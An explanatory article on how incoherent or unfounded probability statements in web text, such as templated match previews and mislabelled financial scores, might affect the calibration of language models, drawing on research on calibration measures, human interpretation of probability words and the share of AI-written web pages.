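# How incoherent probability language in web text may shape language model calibration

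## What are incoherent probability language and model calibration?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a vast collection of existing text. Much of that collection comes from the web, where statements about chance are common, including weather forecasts, betting previews, medical advice and ordinary sentences with "probably" in them. Some of these statements make no sense. A match preview may list three possible results with probabilities that add up to well over 100%, or attach "87%" to something nobody could check. Software can produce thousands of such pages, and many of them may end up in a model's training data.

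Language models also express uncertainty. A chatbot can say it is "90% sure" of an answer, and people may act on that number. Training on incoherent statements of chance might make such numbers less trustworthy. For that to happen, many web pages would have to contain such statements and get past the filters that clean training data. The model would then have to learn the pattern and keep it through the later training that turns it into an assistant. No experiment appears to have tested all these steps together, so the evidence for each step has to be considered separately, and comparing that evidence requires a few fixed terms.

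### Four faults in one preview

Take an invented preview, on an invented website, of a football match between Northgate and Harrow Vale:

> Northgate have won two of their last ten meetings with Harrow Vale. They have a 65% chance of winning, a 30% chance of a draw and a 40% chance of defeat. There is an 87% probability that momentum is with the home side.

A second page on the same site, from the same day and with the same team news, puts Northgate's chance of winning at 48%.

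The most obvious fault is arithmetical. A win, a draw and a defeat exclude one another, and one of them has to happen, so their chances should add up to 100%. Here they add up to 135%. The rule at stake is additivity, one of the basic axioms of probability: the chance that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the word "incoherent" for such figures to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who applied it to degrees of belief that expose their holder to a guaranteed loss. The loss is easy to see in this case. Someone who took the preview's figures as fair prices would pay 65, 30 and 40 cents for three tickets, of which exactly one pays out a dollar. That person spends $1.35 to get $1 back, whatever happens on the pitch. (Bookmakers' odds, turned into percentages, exceed 100%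 on purpose, because the excess is the bookmaker's margin. The fault lies in presenting such figures as probabilities.)

The site also contradicts itself across pages, giving 65% on one and 48% on the other. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) treats this as a failure of coherence too, because a judgment should stay the same as long as the evidence does. Two forecasters with different information can both be coherent, and one forecaster can move from 65% to 48% after the striker breaks a leg. The difference is a fault only when the evidence hasn't changed, which is often hard to establish from the pages themselves.

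The 87% has a different problem because no event corresponds to "momentum is with the home side", so no result could show the figure to be too high or too low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures of calibration need both a confidence score for each claim and a judgment of whether the claim was correct. These measures can't be applied to the momentum sentence, which has a confidence score but can't be judged correct or incorrect.

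Finally, the 65% has no visible connection to the evidence beside it, which is two wins in ten. If the other two figures were 20% and 15%, the forecast for the match would add up to 100% and name events that anyone can check, but the 65% could still have come from a random number generator. Only a record of many matches would show the problem. If a template picks its percentages at random, teams will win about as often when the page gives them 30% as when it gives them 70%.

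"Incoherent probability language" means statements about probability that contradict each other, break the rules of probability, or don't specify an event that could be checked. A number without supporting evidence is not incoherent for that reason alone. It should be treated separately because no filter that reads one page at a time is guaranteed to catch it.

### Coherence and calibration

A set of probabilities is coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world. Calibration is how well probabilities match what actually happens. In the classic illustration from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time in the long run.

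A forecaster can be coherent without being well calibrated. Suppose someone always gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. These forecasts are coherent because the two figures add up to 100%. But if it rains on one day in five, they are poorly calibrated, because both figures are off by 30 percentage points.

Incoherent probabilities can also be perfectly calibrated. For example, suppose a weather site covers two towns. In the first, it rains on 60% of days, and the site always gives a 50% chance of rain and a 40% chance of a dry day. In the second, it rains on 40% of days, and the site always gives a 50% chance of rain and a 60% chance of a dry day. Both sets of figures are incoherent because they add up to 90% in the first town and 110% in the second. Yet across an equal number of days from each town, the 40% claims come true 40% of the time, the 50% claims 50% of the time,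 and the 60% claims 60% of the time. The site is perfectly calibrated because calibration is an average over many claims, and the opposite errors in the two towns' rain forecasts cancel.

This cancelling cannot happen if each event's probability has to match that event's own true frequency. Zhu and Griffiths note that probabilities that are accurate in this sense are always coherent. They also cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies. Incoherence is therefore a sign of error that can be seen before the outcome is known. Whatever happens to Northgate, at least one of the three figures was wrong. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, so researchers test the two properties separately in language models, as Potash (2026) did with seven current models in *Latent Coherence*.

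### Measuring calibration

For a model that answers questions, perfect calibration means

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the fraction of answers given with that confidence that are correct is c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Because the condition applies to groups of answers, it does not show whether 0.8 was the right confidence for any single one.

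Real data never contain enough answers at every exact value of c, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these bins, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 150 answers, 100 of them with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%.

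| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.15 | 100/150 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 | 50/150 |

The ECE is (100/150 × 0.15) + (50/150 × 0) = 0.10. On average, the model's confidence is ten percentage points away from its accuracy, and all of the error comes from the answers given at 90% confidence.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. The model in the example got 105 of 150 answers right, or 70%. If it had given every answer 70% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been useless for telling good answers from bad. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. For this reason, many studies also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a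 correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Confidence of 75% on the first group and 60% on the second would also give an ECE of zero, but a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.210 for the flat 70%. The difference is small because the two groups differ so little in accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that ECE changes with the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify.

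### How training works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in an enormous body of text. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it.

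The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, a standard result that Guo and colleagues restate. In pretraining, these are the frequencies in the text. If "65%" follows a certain phrase in a third of cases, the best prediction gives it a probability of one third, whether or not 65% was a sensible figure. The loss doesn't check whether percentages such as 65, 30 and 40 add up to 100. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of pretraining as a model of the distribution of language in its training text, which inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

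Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on example instructions and replies, on people's preferences between replies, or on rewards for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned in post-training to score well on them does better by guessing than by admitting doubt. An assistant that sounds too sure of itself may therefore have learned to do so from web text, from post-training or from both, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

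### Three readings of a model's uncertainty

"The model's confidence" can mean several quantities. One is the token probability of an answer, which researchers calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a correction for length. This score can change substantially with the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

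Confidence can also be measured by sampling a model repeatedly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, so 40 out of 50 would be 80%. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. The share estimates the total probability of all the wordings of an answer, so it is closely related to the token score, and the term "answer probability" covers both.

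Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase that the model writes to show how sure it is. It may be a percentage such as "80%" or a word such as "certain", "might" or "maybe", which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) calls an epistemic marker.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call these signals "not interchangeable", and recent measurements support this. In an experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026), a user tried to persuade a model during a conversation. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the ECE of its answer likelihoods rose from 0.23 to 0.41. Stated confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy throughout, so the fall was not a real improvement. Signals with similar ECE can also differ in other ways. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large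 Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement among samples had nearly the same ECE, 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement was more than twice as good at separating questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong.

The distinction matters because stated confidence is itself text. When a model writes "90%", the figure comes from its next-token probabilities, and training on any page that contains a percentage can slightly shift those probabilities. The Northgate preview contains nothing about the capital of Australia, so training on a million pages like it should barely change the probability of "Canberra" or the share of sampled answers that say Canberra. It could still change the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

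That argument is about what could happen, but research on models' internal activity makes it plausible. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) searched three open models for two patterns of internal activity, one that tracks how likely an answer is to be right and one that tracks how much confidence the model will state. The two patterns had almost nothing in common, even in base models. When prompts asked only for a confidence rating and not an answer, changing the stated-confidence pattern alone moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined the role of training text more directly in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They estimated that generic passages with confidence wording influenced OLMo2-13B's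 stated confidence more than passages about the question did, although the smaller OLMo2-7B showed the opposite. Their method compares training signals and does not retrain the model without the passages.

Stated confidence is more than a stock phrase, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, beyond what the token probabilities predicted. Some of it reflects the particular question, and bad probability text would have to distort or outweigh that part to do much harm. The separation also fails when the question is itself about a chance. If someone asks a model how likely Northgate are to win, the percentage is the answer, and pages like the invented preview bear directly on the probability the model assigns to it.

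## How consistently do people use probability words and numbers?

Web text would contain conflicting statements about probability even without pages like the Northgate preview. Careful writers use one word for very different probabilities, round their numbers and sometimes break the rules of probability. A language model has to handle this ordinary inconsistency anyway, so it is the baseline for judging any harm from bad pages.

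### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

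As a remedy, Kent drew up a table that assigned numbers to five expressions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. He reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose likelihood nobody could estimate. Some colleagues objected that this made language falsely precise, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

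For a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on 41 such expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Only 16 expressions reached one. "Probably" did so easily, with 90% of analysts putting it close to 75%. There was no consensus on "serious possibility" or on "possibly", which 53% put close to 50%.

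### Stable averages, wide spreads

Later surveys found much the same pattern outside government. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected numbers for 41 phrases from 188 people, and the average for "likely" was 0.72. In Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85, according to the compilation in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

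Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. As a rule of thumb, Mosteller and Youtz found that "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearest end of the scale, while a negative prefix also moves it to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85% and "unlikely" about 15%.

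More recent surveys show individual answers more clearly. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports a 2019 online survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The largest dataset comes from a quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which 5,174 people rated 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of ratings for each phrase. Most of the quiz's participants were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so the general public may well agree less than they did.

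| Phrase | Wark: analysts' most common answer | University of Illinois: median (middle 50% of answers) | Thimons: median (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 90% | 95% (90–98) | 95% (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 90% | 90% (80–95) | 90% (75–95) |
| Likely | 70% | 70% (65–75) | 75% (60–85) |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% (10–30) | 20% (5–30) |
| Might (happen) | 50% | – | 40% (15–60) |
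| Realistic possibility | – | – | 60% (25–80) |

The typical answers have hardly changed in sixty years, but individuals still disagree widely, especially in the middle of the scale. Answers for "realistic possibility" in the quiz span almost the same range as answers for "serious possibility" did on Kent's board. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence officially defines "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance.

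"Possible" is the least consistently used probability word. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which it referred to anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average may describe few people, because readers split into one group near 0% and another near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Kent had already described two uses that would produce such a split. Some people use "possible" for anything between impossible and certain, and others use it for a low probability.

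### What shifts a word's meaning

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how common the events are to begin with, known as their base rates. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that people put a higher number on "probable" in a forecast of snow in the North Carolina mountains for December than in one for October. The effect averaged more than 11 percentage points across nine terms, as Budescu and Wallsten (1995) report in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, and was larger for "likely" and "possible" than for "improbable".

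Professional weather forecasters showed the same effect. The US National Weather Service allowed them to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30% to 50%, but they didn't keep to this meaning when the researchers gave them medical statements. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken to mean 39%, and a "chance" that a flu shot would have life-threatening effects to mean 18%.

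The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words, although the evidence is less consistent. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse. Budescu and Wallsten cite one study that found the opposite and another that found no difference. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, which makes the effects of severity and rarity hard to separate. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) addressed this by comparing equally common conditions. As Ulmer and colleagues describe it, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia.

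Politeness is one possible explanation. A doctor who says deafness is "possible" may be softening bad news, and patients may allow for that. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that people hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. "This might be wrong" could therefore express less doubt in an email to a boss than in one to a friend. Some hedges express no extra doubt. Kent points out that if "we believe" and "it is likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it is likely" would mean odds worse than 3 to 2. Writers rarely intend that. They add "we believe" because "it is likely" alone feels immodest.

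Context doesn't always change the most common answer. Wark repeated some expressions inside sentences from real intelligence documents, and the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the expressions alone. But when Beyth-Marom showed political forecasters 14 terms inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports, they disagreed more about most of the terms than they had without context. Both results can be true because the most common answer can stay the same while the other answers spread out.

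### Differences between people and within one person

When people translate probability words into numbers, their answers differ far more from other people's than from their own on another occasion. Budescu and Wallsten cite this result for army personnel, for psychology students and staff, and for children aged 9 to 15.

People are less consistent when they choose probability words than when they interpret them. In a 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten, 20 people described the probabilities shown by 11 spinners, judging each spinner six times. They came up with 111 different phrases. In about half of the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more than its use varied between people. Someone may always say that "likely" means 70% and still write "likely" about a 60% chance one day and an 80% chance the next. This matters for training data because web pages contain the words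 writers chose, not the numbers they would have given if asked.

Dhami and Wallsten (2005) found that people differed enormously in which probability phrases they used, but that phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies had similar meanings. If one person uses only "doubtful", "possible" and "likely", and another uses only "slim chance", "maybe" and "probable", then the first person's "likely" will mean roughly the same as the second person's "probable", and the middle and lowest phrases will match in the same way. Much of the difference between two people is therefore in which phrase they use at each rank.

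### Rounding and fifty-fifty

Numbers seem to avoid the inconsistency of probability words, and readers tend to prefer them. Budescu and Wallsten describe a survey of 442 students in which 65% initially preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers.

People still tend to give round numbers. In the University of Illinois survey, 85.8% of the answers ended in 0 or 5. Kucharski found that more than half of the answers to his quiz were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in 5. Both surveys asked people to translate phrases into numbers, so they don't show how often forecasters round. Ulmer and colleagues cite linguistic research finding that listeners take multiples of five as approximations and a figure such as 52% as precise. The 87% for Northgate's momentum therefore sounds like a measurement, although nobody measured it.

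Rounding can also make coherent forecasts slightly incoherent. Chances of 47%, 27% and 26% add up to 100%, but rounded to the nearest five they become 45%, 25% and 25%, which add up to 95%. With three outcomes, rounding to the nearest five can shift the total by at most 5 points, and rounding to the nearest ten by at most 10. A check for incoherent totals could therefore allow for rounding and still flag Northgate's 135%, which is far outside that range.

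In 1999, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than to estimate a probability. Wark's results fit that reading, since 50% was the most common answer for "possibly", "might" and "could". But his method may have added to the effect, because he recorded each range by its midpoint, so an analyst who marked everything from 10 to 90 counted as a 50. This ambiguity makes calibration harder to measure. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about every unfamiliar claim will look badly overconfident if most of those claims are false, even if they only meant that they didn't know.

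People can read the same numeric probability correctly and still form different impressions. In *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?*, Windschitl and Weber found that context changed how certain people felt about an event when they answered on scales without numbers.

### How people break the rules of probability

People also make inconsistent probability judgments that rounding or differences in word meaning can't easily explain. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. Their participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank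 teller. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later objected that many people take "probable" in this problem to mean something like "plausible", in which case some of the apparent error comes from how they interpret the word.

People are also inconsistent in simpler comparisons. In Kucharski's quiz, participants chose which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability, and each participant saw one pair twice, in opposite orders. Some chose a different phrase the second time. Some also ranked one phrase above another but then gave it a lower number.

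Other apparent violations arise only when someone turns words into numbers. Lichtenstein and Newman found that "quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11. A forecaster who calls rain quite likely and a dry day quite unlikely has said nothing contradictory, but the two averages add up to 0.90 instead of 1.

The number of possible outcomes can cause a much larger error. Teigen found that Norwegian speakers used phrases such as "great chances" as readily with many alternatives as with few. He concluded that people overestimate probabilities more when there are more alternatives. Budescu and Wallsten prefer another explanation, that people call a chance "good" by comparing it with the probability each outcome would have if all were equally likely. Tsao and Wallsten found in experiments that "even chance" best fitted 50% with two possible outcomes and 25% with four. On that view, a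 writer who gives each of three teams a good chance of the title may be coherent. But if a program replaced each phrase with 70%, the most common answer in Wark's survey, the total would be 210%.

### When variation carries information

Readers can partly work out the causes of most of this human variation. "Likely" means a higher probability in a December snow forecast than in an October one, and "possible" may mean a higher probability from a tactful doctor than from a blunt friend. A reader who knows the speaker and the subject can better guess the intended probability. Readers can learn something about the chance of an event from each of two people who disagree about what "likely" means, but they learn nothing about it from a template's random "65%", however much they know about the website, the teams or the author.

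How informative a probability statement is depends more on where its number came from than on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The National Weather Service used a template, with "slight chance" for 10% or 20% and "likely" for 60% or 70%. These phrases were informative because a forecast determined which one was used. A betting site that fills in the same sentence thousands of times from a good statistical model is just as informative.

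People, like software, can give figures with almost no evidence. A sports writer, for example, can give an 87% probability based on momentum. Kent complained that analysts were not free to write "It is impossible to estimate", because their superiors would demand a figure anyway. When someone says "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea", the figure reflects their ignorance and carries very little information about the event.

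Web text may also lose some of the information in human variation. Dhami and Wallsten could compare phrases by rank because they had each person's full set of probability phrases. A single anonymous forum post may contain one "probably" and few clues about which words its writer would use for a higher or lower chance. From that post alone, it can be impossible to tell a difference between speakers from noise.

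## How much incoherent probability language is on the web?

Nobody appears to have counted the incoherent probability claims on the web. Researchers have counted percentages and phrases such as "I'm sure" in training text, and several teams have estimated how many web pages contain AI-written text. None of them examined whether the probabilities on a page add up or refer to events that anyone could check. Their work does give an idea of how much text could contain such claims and what problems a direct count would face.

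### Certainty phrases and percentages

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) came closest to such a count in *Navigating the Grey Area*, which tested how expressions of confidence in a prompt affect a model's answers. They added one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's", after a trivia question and let the model continue. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered correctly 47% of the time after phrases of doubt and 40% of the time after phrases of certainty. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's". The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 82% after doubt and 79% after certainty. Both models are now several generations old.

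Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating a pattern in their training text, where people who sound certain are often the ones asking questions. They checked by counting 12 phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The posts are part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
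| Seven phrases of certainty | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| The other six phrases of certainty | 34 | 35 |
| Five phrases of doubt | 222 | 436 |

Phrases of certainty were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, but without "I know" the two rates are practically equal. The figures therefore don't show that people who ask questions generally express more certainty. The figures for "I know" may still explain part of GPT-3's drop in accuracy, because that drop came mainly from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which present what follows as a fact. Expressions of doubt were about twice as frequent in answers as in questions, even without "I think", the most common of the five phrases.

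In a further experiment, the added phrases contained percentages. After "I'm 90% sure it's", only 57% of the answers to one set of questions were correct. Raising the figure to 100% lowered the probability of the correct answer in 21 of 28 comparisons. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues read more than 500 uses of "100%" in the Pile, excluded those in computer code, and classified a sample of 100. Forty-four contained a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three claimed complete certainty.

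Percentages in the Pile also cluster on round numbers, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. That count covered only the first million samples and included code, where "width:100%" is a common layout instruction. Many of the other percentages aren't probabilities either, such as "100% organic", and some of the 95s probably come from the statistical term "95% confidence interval". A model might favour certain figures simply because they are common, but their frequency doesn't show that the claims containing them are incoherent. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any model on altered text, so their proposed link between these counts and the models' behaviour remains a hypothesis.

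### How much of the web is AI-written?

AI systems have made it much easier to publish web pages, including ones full of made-up percentages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for training language models. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Since January 2025, the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year, up from less than five a year in the previous two years.

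The share of AI text ranged from 11.6% on the sites with the most links from other important sites, such as Wikimedia and large universities, to 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. Government and university sites had far less AI text than commercial ones.

These estimates depend on software that detects AI writing, which makes two kinds of error. It flags some human writing, and it misses some AI writing. To measure the first error, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period. To measure the second, they used collections of text of known origin, in which the detector caught about 72.5% of the fully AI-generated English text. If p is the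 true share of AI pages, then

share flagged = 0.725p + 0.045(1 − p).

The first term is the AI pages that the detector catches, and the second is the human pages that it flags by mistake. If it flagged 27% of pages, the true share of AI pages would be about 33%. The full model makes this correction separately for different languages and kinds of site, and adds a second detector for English pages.

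The first error rate is more reliable than the second. A stronger commercial detector flagged none of 1,593 early pages that Open Pangram had flagged, which supports treating those flags as mistakes. The second rate is less certain because nobody has a labelled set of AI-written pages from the web, and Open Pangram's detection rate ranged from 66% to 100% across different collections of English test text. Its mistakes also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that site templates triggered them. The detector may therefore flag some pages that ordinary software filled in from a template.

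*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. The equivalent figure from Visokay and colleagues a month later was 32.8%. According to its methodology, Pew reported the share of pages that Open Pangram flagged without correcting for errors, but this explains only a little of the gap. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72.5% of AI text, correcting for both kinds of error would raise Pew's estimate from 10% to only about 13%. The two teams also set different thresholds for the detector, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, on which AI writing is rarer. These choices probably matter more, but how much more is unclear.

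*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites and classified about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) looked for sites that consist mostly of generated text and judged each site on 15 of its pages.

| Study | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
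| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | Sites first archived January–July 2026, mostly generated text | 20.9% |

The last figure is a lower bound, because the detector in that study missed nearly all text from several of the newest models. It also leaves out many relevant pages, because He and colleagues discarded short pages, repetitive pages, and pages that shared more than half of their text with others on the same site. The detector might never have scored a site that prints the same forecast for thousands of matches, changing only the names and numbers. The study does show how much one publisher can produce, since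 one owner's 18 sites held more than 290,000 posts.

None of these studies examined probability claims, although Dolezal and colleagues did check facts. They had a model extract up to five verifiable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (r = −0.19, p = 0.27). This is mildly reassuring about facts but is little evidence about probabilities, because the researchers told the model to skip predictions, which would include forecasts such as "Northgate have a 65% chance of winning".

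AI authorship therefore can't stand in for incoherence, since people and language models can both publish figures that add up and figures that don't.

### Real pages that print probabilities

Websites published probabilities in bulk long before language models could write them, often by inserting figures from a database into a fixed sentence. Financial sites have many figures they could use this way, such as the Altman Z-score, a 1968 formula that combines five financial ratios to identify companies at risk of bankruptcy. Fair Value Labs, an investing website, describes it as "a single number predicting the probability of bankruptcy within two years", then says that a score below 1.8 signals distress and one above 3.0 is safe. The score isn't a probability of bankruptcy, since it can exceed 1 and a higher score means a lower risk. An investor will probably understand the description anyway,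 but a template that printed it beside every company's score would mislabel thousands of numbers as probabilities.

The same page reports that the score correctly predicted bankruptcy 72% of the time in the original study. A careless template could wrongly turn this into "a 72% chance of bankruptcy" for every company with a low score. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 companies go bankrupt, and that the score flags 72% of them, or 144. If it also flags 6% of the 9,800 healthy companies, or 588, then only 144 of the 732 flagged companies, or about 20%, would go bankrupt.

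Other bankruptcy figures have a clearer meaning. GuruFocus' *Probability of Financial Distress* comes from a published statistical model with eight inputs, such as the company's cash and the volatility of its share price. CreditRiskMonitor (2025) sells a score that estimates a company's chance of filing for bankruptcy within twelve months, an event anyone can check.

Sports pages often take their percentages from betting odds. Before the 2024 season of the National Football League (NFL), Sports Illustrated converted the odds for all 32 teams to win their divisions into what it called "implied probability". Such figures include the bookmaker's margin. Before one game in 2025, the odds were −290 for the Cincinnati Bengals and +235 for the New York Jets. A bettor who staked $290 to win $100 on the Bengals would break even if they won 290/390 of the time, or 74.4%. The figure for the Jets was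 100/335, or 29.9%, and the two rounded figures add up to 104.3%. Readers can tell from the word "implied" that these are betting prices. If another site copied the figures and called them the teams' chances of winning, its page would be incoherent.

By contrast, the betting newsletter Probly gave coherent probabilities when it put the Baltimore Ravens' chance of beating Carolina at 84.2% and gave Carolina the remaining 15.8%.

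Price forecasts can break the rules of probability less visibly. Suppose a page gives a share a 60% chance of ending the year above $100 and, a few paragraphs later, a 70% chance of ending it above $120. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but they can't both be right, because any share above $120 is also above $100.

The real pages described here are less incoherent than the invented Northgate preview. Their clearest fault is the mislabelled Z-score, and most of the other oddities make sense once the reader knows what the number measures. A handful of pages can't show how common either kind is.

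### How a count could work

A count would require a random sample of pages, including the short and repetitive ones that He and colleagues discarded. Researchers should sample websites first and then pages within them, as Visokay and colleagues did. Otherwise the result could depend heavily on whether the sample included a few enormous template sites. A site that published a new forecast page for each of 5,000 shares every day would add more than 1.8 million pages in a year.

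Next, a program would search for percentages, odds and probability words, and discard uses such as "width:100%". For each remaining claim, a language model could record the event, the probability, the date, the time period and who made the claim. People would need to check a sample of these records. They would also have to judge whether the event can be checked at all, which is the problem with Northgate's "momentum".

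Researchers could then compare claims about the same or related events, using existing tests of AI models' forecasts. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes several. The chances that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change its answer. Forecasts of a quantity that can only grow, such as how many people have ever climbed Everest, shouldn't be lower for later years.

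Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are combined. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the condition

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the chance that a day is warm, rainy or both, so it can't be more than 100%. Suppose a page gives an 80% chance of warmth, a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of both. Any two of these figures are consistent with each other, but all three together break the rule, because 80% + 70% − 40% = 110%.

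Tests like these would raise many false alarms, including these:

- **Betting odds.** Implied probabilities exceed 100% by design.
- **Rounding.** Even software output can miss 100% slightly. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which tested the coherence of AI classifiers, rescaled a set of probabilities that added up to 0.9999 before analysing it.
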